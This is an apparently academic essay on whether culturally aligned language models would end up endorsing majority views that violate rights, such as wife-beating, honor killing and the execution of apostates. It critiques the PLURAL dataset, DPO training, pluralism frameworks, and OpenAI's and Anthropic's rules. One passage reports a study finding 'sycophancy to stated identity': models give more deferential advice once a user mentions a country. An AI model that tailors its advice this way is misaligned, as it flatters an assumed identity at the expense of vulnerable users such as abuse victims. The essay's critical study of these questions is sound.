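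They first sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what they ought to pursue. They dropped questions about personal practice, such as how often someone attends services, and about facts, such as whether elections are fair. Dropping the factual questions avoids the mistake in Zhou's study, which counted it as a rights violation to report that officials bar opposition candidates.

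The first release samples 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each national population by sex, age and education. The 20 include Sweden, Brazil, China, Zimbabwe and Malaysia, but not Pakistan, Nigeria, Uganda or any Arab country. The same method could extend to all 92 countries, including Iraq and Pakistan.

Suppose a survey respondent, a 55-year-old Zimbabwean man, agrees that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A language model receives the question, his answer, and details about him such as his age and sex. It then writes five everyday dilemmas that someone like him might bring to a chatbot, each with a reply he would prefer and one he would not.

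One dilemma might come from a shop owner who has to lay off one of two assistants. The woman sells more, but the man has four children. The preferred reply would be to keep the man, because a man without work can't support his household, and the dispreferred reply would be to keep the better seller. The instructions tell the language model to "take sides" and argue strongly for the respondent's answer. A second prompt then asks for a full-length version of each reply that is "a convincing answer".

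The man gave the interviewer a short answer about jobs in general. By this stage, the data also include reasons for his answer and the claim that a shop owner should dismiss a better worker, both of which the language model added.

The method also discards information about how strongly people hold a view. The half of Tajik respondents who rated wife-beating at 2 out of 10 were mostly condemning it. A pipeline that must produce a forceful argument for one side would have to turn a 2 into either a condemnation or a defence.

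A published example shows the same problem with a different right. A Brazilian factory worker says there have been two accidents in a month and asks whether to join an unofficial strike for safer conditions. The preferred reply, based on the answers of a woman in her fifties, tells the worker not to join and to report the dangers through official channels. The survey presumably asked her whether she would ever join such a strike. PLURAL turns her answer into advice for someone else, whose workplace may be more dangerous than hers.

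Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% followed the direction of the respondent's answers. They say the full dataset has about 500,000 examples, but multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five examples per group gives only 410,000.

### Which rights questions are in the data

The researchers name two contested positions in the data, that men should have more right to jobs than women and that bribery is justifiable. In the survey, bribery and homosexuality are in the same list of items rated on a ten-point scale. Because PLURAL keeps the questions from one list together, homosexuality is presumably included too. But the language model receives a respondent's whole list at once and writes only five dilemmas from it, so whether they concern gay people, abortion or fare-dodging depends largely on the model.

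The pooled survey probably has no question about wife-beating. It has fewer questions than the World Values Survey alone because it relies on a core shared with the European Values Study, whose list of justifiable actions doesn't appear to include wife-beating. The pooled survey also doesn't cover honor killing or the execution of apostates. PLURAL therefore tests the objection mainly on discrimination and moral disapproval, and even a 92-country version would leave out the most violent cases.

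### Training on the pairs

To train a model on these pairs, the researchers used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to dispreferred ones. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

The preferred reply is w and the dispreferred one is l. The probability the model now gives a reply is p, and the probability it gave before training is p₀. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and the researchers set it at 0.1.

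Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes "keep the man" a hundred times as likely and "keep the better seller" a hundredth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.34. Small changes in the probability of each word are enough to produce changes that large, because they multiply over a reply hundreds of words long.

Other Zimbabweans in the sample disagree with our respondent, and their pairs train the model towards the opposite reply. Suppose 60 of the 100 agree with him and 40 don't. In theory, if DPO ran until it fitted these preferences perfectly, it would multiply the odds of the majority's reply by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), or 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58. A model that started out evenly split would then give the majority's reply about 98% of the time. So although the dataset includes the minority's answers, training on them this way could nearly remove the minority's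 view from the model's replies. Distributional pluralism would require the model to express that view 40% of the time.

### How far the models moved

The actual training was much too light to reach that limit. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, on about 18,000 pairs each. They tested the models with GLOBE, which scores societies on nine cultural dimensions using answers from more than 17,300 middle managers. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to share bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the gap between each model's scores and its country's across the nine dimensions.

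This error fell by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. For India, the researchers also tried training on dilemmas written for invented Indian personas, which cut the error by 7.0%. Training on the same number of PLURAL pairs cut it by 18.1%, so some of the reduction came from the real survey answers. The gains were smaller in two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, at 6.7% and 6.0% for Brazil.

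The error for India fell 27.7%, from 1.304 points to 0.943, but it is still large, since the profiles of any two of the five countries differ by only 0.494 on average. The Indian study's standard was that a model should at least be closer to India than Americans are. The India model probably fails that standard again, because a typical other country in the group would match India better.

The five trained models also differed from one another by only 0.089 points on average, 18% of the variation between the countries themselves. If the Brazil and India models differ by that much, the Brazil model's error on India's profile is at most 1.032. Training on Brazilians would then have reduced that error by at least three-quarters as much as training on Indians did. Most of the improvement for India seems to come from a shift common to all five models, perhaps away from typical American chatbot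 advice, rather than from anything specifically Indian.

The researchers acknowledge this compression and attribute it to the training method. The dataset itself retains national differences. A simple classifier identified which of the five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time from the generated replies and 89% of the time from the original survey answers. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the preferred replies instead of using DPO, it kept up to 30% of the variation between countries.

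### What the human raters judged

People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the replies without knowing which model had written them. The estimated chance that they would pick the PLURAL model's reply over the original model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers couldn't recruit enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe.

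These figures overstate the difference a user would notice, because raters saw only dilemmas drawn from the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most. The raters also weren't typical of their countries. Of the 68 Indians who took part in this and a second comparison, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

The researchers asked raters which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. An Indian woman could pick the reply that favours men because she recognises the attitude, and still be angry to get it from a chatbot. The researchers also asked which reply better matched the raters' own values, but based their results only on the first question. One Japanese rater wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The ratings are evidence that the models describe national values somewhat better,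 but they can't show that anyone wants advice based on those values.

### Why gender equality barely moved

Averaged across the five countries, the models moved closer on seven of the nine dimensions. They got worse on the dimension covering kindness and generosity and barely changed on gender equality.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible. Matching some countries would require less egalitarian replies, such as endorsing unequal rights to work, and a model already trained against sexist answers may not give them. If so, the invented Zimbabwean's five examples had little effect, and Llama's earlier training unintentionally limited what it could learn from surveys.

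One simpler explanation is that the training data had too few examples on gender to change much. The job-rights question belongs to only one of the 41 groups, and about 2% of the training pairs come from that group. An average can also hide opposite changes in different countries. And because the error measures only the size of a gap, a model that went from half a point too egalitarian to half a point not egalitarian enough would show no change. The worsening on kindness suggests that some dimensions failed to improve for reasons unrelated to safety.

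Sweden is in both PLURAL and GLOBE, so it could help to settle whether safety training or the training data stops models from changing. If safety training is the cause, a model trained on data from Swedes should move freely towards Swedish views on gender, while one trained on data from Zimbabweans should not move. If neither model moves, the training data are the more likely cause.

### Other ways to train on survey answers

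CultureLLM, an earlier method, trains on country-level summaries. Agarwal and colleagues criticise this approach for losing the differences within each country. Under such a method, our Zimbabwean's view would count only as far as it changed the national summary.

In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep different groups' values separate within one model. They argue that a model trained on conflicting values produces a bland average that represents nobody. Their system adds eight small modules to a model and activates two of them for each input, depending on the question and the user's profile, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". On Llama 3.1, it predicted 50.5% of individual World Values Survey answers correctly, compared with 45.3% when they retrained the entire model without the modules.

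Their theory separates tasks with one best answer for everyone, such as safety and mathematics, from cultural questions, where conflicting values can be equally valid. This would protect rights if somebody put each question in the right category. But the survey includes whether a husband may beat his wife as a cultural question, even though it is a safety question for the woman who asks it. A system that adapts to the user's profile could also give her and her husband different answers.

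Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, show how easy this kind of training has become. They compared models from the United States, Poland and China with survey answers from 63 demographic groups in three countries. None of the models matched its home country best, and the Chinese model matched Chinese people worst. They then retrained each model on the five groups it had matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on a single chip. For the Polish model, this cut the measured error by 16.8% and improved the match to all five target groups. But after retraining, the groups it matched worst were older Chinese people instead of older Americans.

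They call any distance from the survey "bias", so a model that is more tolerant of gay people than the respondents counts as biased, just as a tolerant model scored badly for Libya. The same applies to CUMA's survey score, so neither measure gives a developer a reason to leave out harmful answers.

Developers can also ask people directly which replies they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* offers 233,319 comparisons of chatbot replies by people in five countries. In PLURAL's tests, a model trained on the Indian part of these data did worse than the PLURAL model, and Indian raters found its replies less typical of India. But the comparisons measure what people want from a chatbot, which surveys don't. For example, a man who thinks men should come first for jobs might still want a chatbot to help his daughter find work.

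With this kind of data, it still matters whose views are counted. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that training that preserved disagreement among raters, including minority views, reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict.

### "We do not impose our values on the dataset"

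PLURAL's ethics statement acknowledges that if a respondent says men should have more right to jobs than women, the pipeline "faithfully generates data justifying those positions". The researchers leave it to "the alignment community" to decide what to do about them.

There are good reasons to keep such answers. Removing them would misrepresent what people told the interviewers. Researchers also need them to test whether safety training prevents models from adopting sexist positions, and to build models that detect sexist advice. Filtering them would require choosing a standard for 92 countries, and a small university team may reasonably doubt that it should make that choice.

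But the researchers did make a choice about what AI should say. They excluded questions about facts and personal practice because the answers don't specify "what AI should recommend" in a dilemma. This implies that the answers they kept do specify it, yet they say they are leaving that normative question open. A survey answer shows what a person believes. It becomes a recommendation only when the pipeline turns it into one, adding arguments the person never gave and an instruction to be convincing.

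Publishing the examples ready for training also sets a default. A developer who uses the whole dataset trains a model to favour men for jobs wherever most respondents do, without having decided to. Preventing that takes extra work, and the women who would lose the jobs are unlikely to be among the people fine-tuning models.

The researchers could have made the decision easier for others by training a second Zimbabwean model without the job-rights examples, about 2% of the total, and comparing its error with the first model's. If the two scored almost the same, a developer would know that leaving out our respondent's view on women's jobs reduces cultural alignment very little. If the second did much worse, supporters of representation would have their first measurement of how much alignment is lost through such a filter.

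## Replies that keep representation as the goal

A developer who removes the job-rights examples from a dataset gives up some representation to protect women. Several replies to the objection are attempts to avoid this trade-off. According to most of them, an AI can represent a population without endorsing abuse, but according to one, the AI should endorse whatever the population believes.

### Describing without endorsing

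Suppose a social worker who has just moved to Manila asks a chatbot, "What do people here think about a man beating his wife?" The chatbot tells her that in a 2019 survey about 47% of Filipinos said this was never justifiable, 9% said it always was, and most others chose something in between. This is a good answer because she needs to know what her clients' relatives may believe, and the chatbot tells her without taking a side.

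One of her clients then asks the same chatbot, "My husband hit me for going out without telling him. Should I apologise?" If it repeats the percentages, it hasn't answered her, but she may well take them as an answer. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a reply is relevant and fill in whatever would make it so. A driver who has run out of petrol and is told there is a garage round the corner assumes it is open. Similarly, a woman who asks whether to apologise and is told that half the country wouldn't rule out what her husband did may conclude that she should.

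This reply accepts premises 1 and 2 of the objection but denies that line 3 follows, and it has good philosophical support. David Hume argued that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do, and *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies his argument to AI. A person who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment, following the crowd or misunderstanding the question, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because what people ought to choose is a separate question from what they do choose.

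But the same argument means the survey can't supply the right answer to the client either. A chatbot that tells her "No, you did nothing wrong" must get that judgement from somewhere other than the distribution of Filipino answers, and defenders of description still have to say where.

Some tasks leave no room for description. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that content moderation systems also use language models, and that users may not know a model is involved. If someone posts advice to husbands on beating disobedient wives, the model has to remove the post or leave it up.

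When a model can describe public opinion, its description has to be accurate. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found that models asked to forecast survey answers had a "coarse but directionally useful" picture of Arabic-speaking countries, India, China, Colombia and Kenya. They did worse on Britain, Canada and the United States, where the forecasts needed smaller adjustments. A coarse picture isn't enough to tell whether 48% or 52% of Iraqis hold a view. A model that can look up the survey should do so and give the year and the wording of the question.

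Models can also slip from describing a country's values to applying them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how strongly three models favoured the individual over the group. Their answers were 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations less individualist when a user stated a country, although the comparison partly mixes this effect with differences between the countries tested. The paper calls one model's behaviour "sycophancy to stated identity". The client in Manila might mention where she lives only to get help finding a local shelter, and as a result receive advice that is more deferential to her husband.

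### Presenting the reasonable views

An Overton-pluralistic model would answer her by setting out the reasonable views on whether she should apologise. This changes premise 1, because the model represents a range of opinion instead of the majority view. At worst, it presents X as reasonable. Whether that is much of an improvement depends on who decides what is reasonable.

Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it, so a majority view always qualifies. The same test can exclude the people who most need a hearing. In Pew's figures on the death penalty for leaving Islam, 88% of Egyptian Muslims favoured it and 10% opposed it. If a view needs 15% support to count as reasonable, a model for Egyptian Muslims would present execution as the only reasonable view. If the threshold is 10%, the Egyptian opponents' view qualifies, but so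 does support for executing apostates in Indonesia (16% in favour), Lebanon (17%) and Tunisia (18%), where most Muslims oppose it. No single threshold includes the Egyptian dissenters and keeps the death penalty out of the other three countries.

The other way to meet the definition, through evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive, suits questions of fact better than moral questions, because people disagree about what would count as evidence that a convert deserves to die.

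Political philosophers often use "reasonable" in a sense unrelated to popularity. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that reasonable people accept that others can think carefully and still reach different religious and moral views, and so don't use state power to suppress those views. By this standard, a law that executes converts is unreasonable even if 88% support it, and the 10% who oppose it are reasonable. A developer who adopts Rawls's test can leave out a majority view on principle. But the test is a liberal standard that many of the Egyptians in Pew's survey would presumably reject. The developer would then represent only opinions that meet a condition the population didn't choose.

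In practice, a model may decide which views to include. To collect a wider range of replies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* prompted models to write four responses "that represent diverse values", without listing any values. This worked well on everyday prompts, raising the share of four-response sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%. A developer could build an Overton-pluralistic chatbot on the same instruction, but the model's earlier training would then determine which views it included.

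Even a well-chosen range of views may be the wrong kind of answer for the client in Manila. If the range includes the view that she should apologise, the chatbot has presented that to her as a respectable opinion, and if it doesn't, the developer has already decided the question.

### What people want from a chatbot

Perhaps the objection relies on the wrong survey question. Pew asked Muslims what the law should do to apostates, not what a chatbot should say to someone who is thinking of leaving Islam. People expect a doctor to treat patients whose conduct they condemn, and they may expect something similar of an AI. On this view, an AI should follow people's wishes about how AI should behave. That revises premise 1, and premise 2 no longer supports line 3, because a majority that endorses X may not want a chatbot to endorse it.

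The best evidence comes from the study behind the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short replies. Two leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a model's default answer. Most of the prompts tested one of the cultural map's two dimensions, traditional versus secular values or survival versus self-expression.

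Those dimensions clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey, but they didn't account for significant variation between the five countries in people's choices of chatbot replies. People within each country differed a great deal in their choices. The researchers conclude that nobody should assume general social surveys apply directly to ordinary uses of chatbots. If they are right, much of the work on matching models to national survey answers has relied on the wrong data.

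But the result may partly reflect how the study scored people. A traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, and each person's score was the average. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices. If people had ignored values and chosen the reply with the nicest tone, their scores would centre on 0.5 in every country, and by chance about one person in four would still score below 0.3 or above 0.7. One would therefore expect wide variation within countries and little between them even if values hardly affected the choices. The researchers acknowledge that people may have judged the replies on other grounds.

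The study barely touches on rights. Its 60 prompts cover topics such as travel, jokes, the Normans and a wedding toast. A few sets of replies varied in their view of gender roles, but the main analysis excludes those sets. A separate group of 3,603 annotators produced the public dataset. The instruction for generating its preset prompts excluded politics, hate speech and "human rights and civil rights". Annotators also wrote their own prompts and could bring up religion, politics or family, so some conversations may concern rights.

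The researchers themselves argue that a dataset can't reveal a preference for a kind of reply that nobody was offered, just as a choice between an apple and a banana can't reveal that someone wanted a different fruit. By the same reasoning, a study that never offers a reply defending a beating can't show that people would reject one.

A survey by Google researchers comes slightly closer. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, asked 5,629 people in 13 countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, whether there were parts of their culture that AI should never represent. In most of the countries, at least 30% said yes. Those who did often named religion, sacred rituals and painful history. The answers concern how AI portrays a culture and don't show what people want it to advise.

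A person's wish about AI can work against other people. One Indonesian respondent thought events such as massacres were better left unshown, but survivors might want them shown. The same problem arises with any record of what users prefer. A husband may choose the reply that says he was right to hit his wife, and the dataset records his preference but not hers. The Community Alignment researchers say they don't recommend steering models towards every preference, and they mention personalization "with bounds".

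Researchers could easily test this directly by showing Jordanians several replies to a woman whose brother has threatened to kill her, including one that takes the brother's side, and asking which a chatbot should give. If most people chose the reply that protected her, a developer could represent Jordanians' wishes without endorsing honor killing. If most chose the reply that took the brother's side, the original objection would be stronger, because the majority would be asking the AI itself to endorse the killing.

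### A nation is not a culture

Other critics dispute premise 2. They say that the objection wrongly equates a culture with a national majority, as does much of the research it is aimed at. In their view, the survey may be accurate, but Malaysians or Nigerians don't share one set of values that a majority could express.

Social scientists disagree about how far that is true. According to Wightman and colleagues, some researchers find that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend nations as strong cultural units around which people organise their lives. Their own results partly support both sides. They compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, and tried to predict how closely each person's answers matched a model's. For most models, a person's country alone explained between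 15% and 22% of the variation. That was at least as much as 15 social factors combined, including age, sex, education, income and religion. Together, country and social factors explained between 28% and 43%.

So country matters in its own right, not only as a stand-in for income or religion. But more than half of the variation is between people who share a country and the same measured social traits. These figures measure how well people match existing models, which isn't quite the same as how much they differ from each other.

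Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, looked for several cultures within one country. They used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that treats a survey like an exam whose answer key has been lost. People who agree most with everyone else get a higher "competence" score, and the method reconstructs the key as an average weighted by those scores:

key = (c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

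One study compared ten models with people in five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five with more, such as Malaysia and Peru. The models agreed with one another more than the human respondents did in ten of twelve subject areas in the more diverse countries, and in eight of twelve in the less diverse ones.

Pothugunta and Lalor take this as a sign that models erase human diversity. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten models could all correctly name a country's most common answer and still be able to report that many people there disagree. On ethical norms, the area that includes the wife-beating question, the models instead agreed with one another less than people did, and their consensus answer matched the human one on only 34% of questions in the diverse countries and 50% in the others.

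The method also gives less weight to people who disagree with their neighbours, which is awkward for anyone who wants to protect dissenters. Suppose seven villagers rate wife-beating at 5 out of 10 and three rate it at 1. The plain average is 3.8. If the three also disagree with their neighbours on most other moral questions, they might get a competence of 0.4 while everyone else gets 1, and the key rises to 4.4. A woman who rejects her village's norms therefore counts for less in the description of her own culture. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score doesn't mean better cultural knowledge, but the weighting still favours people who conform. They also sort countries by ethnic diversity, so their comparison doesn't separate out women, converts or gay people.

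Training on national data can silence such people further. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan and Tajikistan. They asked the models to answer as particular people, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Every model matched real respondents better after training. But real people gave 3.6 different answers per question on average, while the trained models gave between 1.1 and 1.7.

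Sometimes the answer that remained after training wasn't even the most common one. When asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time, which is a safe guess because it is close to most people's answers. Training made every model family worse at matching one Nigerian persona, and in the worst case the match fell from 52% to 38%. The training data came from only 20 people per country, and the researchers didn't test preference-based methods like the one used for PLURAL. Still, the result supports the complaint that improving a model's national score can make it represent a minority less well.

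Dividing a nation into smaller cultures wouldn't remove the objection, though. A province, sect or village can also have a majority that endorses the rights violation, and its dissenters may be more exposed than in the nation as a whole. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued similarly in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1999) that group rights often strengthen men's control over women in the group.

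### Giving more weight to the people affected

A developer could instead count some people's answers more heavily and still be representing the public. In "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Wives have more at stake than husbands in whether a husband may beat his wife, and converts have more at stake than anyone else in the punishment for conversion.

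Giving extra weight to the answers of the people affected doesn't reliably produce the answer that protects them. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, women in most countries accepted wife-beating more often than men did, so counting women's answers more heavily would raise the overall acceptance rate. In other cases, the people affected are missing from the data, as Afghan converts are from Pew's, so weighting can't recover their views.

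Even when a group includes people whose rights are at stake, they may be very few. Imagine a hundred Egyptian Muslims, of whom 88 favour the death penalty for leaving Islam and 12 don't. One of the 12 secretly wants to leave. For the two sides to balance, her answer would have to count as much as 77 other people's. A developer might justify counting it two or five times because she has more at stake. But a developer who picks 77 because it gives the right result has given her a veto and is no longer representing the group's opinion.

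Ronald Dworkin suggested a more principled way to decide which preferences count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want for others, which he called external preferences, and argued that counting external preferences can deny people equal treatment. A man's wish to remain a Muslim is personal, while his wish to see people executed for leaving Islam is external. If a developer counted only personal preferences, almost all the support for X would drop out. But the developer would also have to exclude a straight woman's belief that her gay neighbours should be safe, and a husband's conviction that no man should hit his wife. The remaining preferences, about people's own lives, are worth representing, but they leave out much of what people mean by their values.

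### Accepting the result

The last option is to reject premise 4 and hold that a local model should express what local people believe, even about X. Some AI researchers come close to this position without defending it. PLURAL encodes discriminatory answers faithfully and leaves others to decide what to do with them. Branco and colleagues want models to "respect and/or support" whatever a group regards as its own culture. But their test has 327 questions with factual answers, and their guidelines give "Who is right in the debate over the legalization of abortion?" as an example of a question to avoid.

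The classic statement of this position dates from 1947, when the Universal Declaration was being drafted. The board of the American Anthropological Association warned against a declaration based only on Western European and American values, arguing that standards are relative to the culture they come from. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that a people is entitled to govern itself even when outsiders think it is wrong. A company in California is not accountable to anyone in Amman or Kampala, and colonial powers also believed that they were improving the people they ruled. The company's values are not a safe standard either. As recently as 2007, fewer than half of Americans said that society should accept homosexuality, and a model built on American opinion at that time might have sounded just as confident as today's models.

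This is a serious argument against letting a few companies set the world's morals, but a much weaker one for endorsing X. A people governs itself through its institutions, not surveys, and a model that recommended executing Egyptian apostates would go further than Egypt's own law. The argument from fallibility also applies to everyone. If Americans could be wrong about homosexuality, so can Ugandans. And a later change in public opinion can't help a convert the state has already executed.

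The relativist version has a further problem, which Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972). Its premise is that right and wrong are relative to each society, and its conclusion is that outsiders ought not to interfere. But that "ought" is meant to apply to every society, so it can't be relative in the same way.

It also isn't clear who speaks for the locals. In the debates over the Universal Declaration in 1948, Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion and abstained from the final vote. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the same right by citing the Quran. He belonged to the Ahmadi community, which Pakistan's constitution has classed as non-Muslim since 1974. Anyone building a model to represent what Pakistanis believe would have to choose between Khan's reading of Islam and that of the three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims who favour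 executing apostates.

Accepting a model that reflects the majority view is easier to defend where that view violates nobody's rights. Someone could accept a Turkish model that calls homosexuality immoral and still refuse to let an Egyptian model recommend an execution. To explain the difference, they would have to say which rights a majority can't override.

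## Replies that limit representation by fixed standards

Most researchers who want AI to represent populations would set limits in advance, which revises premise 1 of the objection. It is hard to find limits that exclude wife-beating, honor killing, executing apostates and prosecuting gay people for a stated reason beyond the developer's dislike of these practices.

### Limits that supporters of pluralism accept

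Sorensen and colleagues allow for limits on all three of their kinds of pluralism. A developer can exclude unsafe answers from the range of reasonable views, and can refuse to steer a model towards some attributes, such as hate speech. A developer can also exclude unsafe answers from a model that samples from a population's answers. If "never" were the only acceptable answer on wife-beating, a model of Iraqi opinion would give it every time instead of 48% of the time. That model would be safer but would no longer match Iraqi opinion. Sorensen and colleagues don't list what to exclude, and they concede that the choice could be subjective or arbitrary.

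They also describe a way to restrain majorities without listing forbidden answers. A panel of people rates each possible reply, and a formula combines the ratings into one score:

w = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Each u is one person's rating, n is the number of people, and α controls how much low ratings count. At α = 0 the score is the plain average. As α rises, the score moves towards the lowest rating that anyone gave. (At exactly α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

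Suppose the hundred Egyptian Muslims from the earlier example rate two replies from 1 to 10. The 88 who favour executing apostates give a 10 to the reply that endorses the penalty and a 3 to the one that opposes it. The other 12 give the first reply a 1 and the second a 10.

| α | Reply endorsing the penalty | Reply opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
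| Very large | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The opposing reply wins once α passes a threshold between 2 and 3. But the ratings don't determine α, so choosing it raises the same problem as choosing how much weight to give a convert's answer. The protection is also fragile, because if a single supporter of the penalty gave the opposing reply a 1, the two replies would have the same lowest rating.

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) ask who should set the limits on models that adapt to each user. Under their scheme, the company that provides the model must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. That company, or another that builds an application on the model, may then add further restrictions. Users can personalise the model within those limits.

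The compulsory limits therefore depend on each country's law. A ban on threats would stop a model from helping the brother in Amman frighten his sister. But Uganda's 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act criminalizes promoting homosexuality, so a provider that followed local law might have to block reassuring advice to the father in Kampala. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a model's political views could vary "only within the limits of liberal democratic values". That limit would exclude support for executing apostates, but their scheme lets companies decide whether to adopt it where the law doesn't require it.

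In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers may have to constrain AI against oppressive or harmful practices "even if these practices command widespread support within a given society". To avoid imposing the designers' own values, Gabriel looks for principles that people from different traditions can each accept for their own reasons, a kind of agreement Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the leading candidate, because philosophers have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) makes a similar case, that religious, ethical and political arguments largely converge on certain basic protections.

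Even when traditions agree on a standard, the people who belong to them may not. Almost everyone may accept that people deserve protection from violence, while many make an exception for a disobedient wife or a convert. Gabriel raises a similar doubt about codes of AI ethics, whose signatories can all endorse a word like "fairness" because each understands it differently.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the wife, the sister, the convert or the gay son has strong reason to reject all four practices. But a believer who thinks apostates lead others to damnation could object that the choosers aren't told the most important fact, that the religion is true. The argument works only on people willing to set that conviction aside when they make rules for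 others.

### Rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers have already had to choose some limits. In its published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says a model should generally answer a moral question such as "Should euthanasia be legal?" by describing the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If the question is about a fundamental human rights violation, such as genocide or slavery, the model should clearly state that it is wrong.

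The answer to each of the four questions depends on how the model classifies the question. Honor killing is the easiest to classify, because OpenAI has other rules against causing physical harm that no user or developer can change. Wife-beating presumably counts as a rights violation too. Executing apostates is harder to classify, since it violates religious freedom but is also a form of capital punishment, which a model might treat like euthanasia. The model should presumably stay neutral on whether homosexuality is immoral. The UN Human Rights Committee considers criminalizing homosexuality a rights violation, but the 65 governments that punish it do not.

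When a model does stay neutral, it should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The view that homosexuality is immoral gets most of the space if the relevant public is Turkey's, but little if it is Britain's.

One of OpenAI's examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The example favors an answer that describes the jirga's value to communities and mentions criticism that some rulings breach human rights standards over one that recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. This preference seems right when the user is curious about the institution. But some jirgas have ordered families to hand over girls in marriage to end a feud, and a girl facing such an order needs more than a mention of criticism.

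The rule on moral questions is a default that users and developers can change. For example, a developer can have the model argue against affirmative action. OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, adapting to a country will not override this rule unless the law requires it. The company also promises to be open about changes that local laws require. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. A Jordanian company could therefore switch off the default, leaving only the fixed rules. OpenAI's red lines forbid using its models to facilitate persecution, which covers compiling a list of converts more clearly than it covers telling a student that converts deserve to die.

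Anthropic leaves more to its models' judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons, but none of them covers the four questions. Otherwise the model has to weigh many values, including equality, religious freedom, the safety of vulnerable groups, the rule of law, and communities and their traditions. Anthropic also sets a very strong default in favour of norms that most humans share, such as opposition to murder, torture and abuse. This default protects the wife and the sister. It is also based on majority agreement, but among humans generally, so a majority in one country couldn't remove it.

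Anthropic wants its model to give balanced information on contested political questions and usually not share its own opinions. As with OpenAI's rules, the answer therefore depends on how the model classifies the question. A model that classified apostasy laws as contested would describe both sides, while one that classified them as persecution would condemn them. But Anthropic also tells its models to give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever an application's developer has instructed. For the woman in Amman, this information matters more than whether the model condemns honor killing.

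### Kazeev and Phan's floor

Kazeev and Phan want a minimum standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They propose that a model should aim to be competent, meaning that its advice works, but only by means that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. If no reply meets those conditions, the model should refuse.

Kazeev and Phan chose these standards because each can be tested against something other than approval. Researchers can compare a model's claims with reality, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. They can also assess how predictably and impartially officials apply the law. A model may adapt to local values when no such test favours one side and neither side breaches the floor. Kazeev and Phan's examples include individualism versus collectivism and economic growth versus conservation.

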